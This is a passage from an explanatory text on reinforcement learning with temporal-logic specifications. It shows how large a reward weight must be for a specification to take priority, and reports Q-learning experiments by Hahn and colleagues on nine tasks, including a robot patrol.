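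The reward f must be large enough to give the specification priority over the usual rewards. If those rewards lie between 0 and 1 and λ is 0.99, the discounted totals of two policies differ by at most 100. Suppose the best satisfaction probability among positional policies is 0.2 above the next best. A robot that settles for the next best loses 0.2f, so any f above 500 is enough when ζ is close enough to 1. As in the earlier translation, suitable parameters generally depend on the unknown transition probabilities.

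Hahn and colleagues tested the method with Q-learning on nine tasks, whose products had between 6 and 1,254 states. They checked the values of the learned policies against exact values computed from the known models. For the patrol with the loose wire, f = 10 and ζ = 0.5 were enough, and the robot patrolled by the safe route after 350,000 episodes. They used f = 500 for a task with only six product states, where the rewards express a preference between two sets of states that both satisfy the specification.
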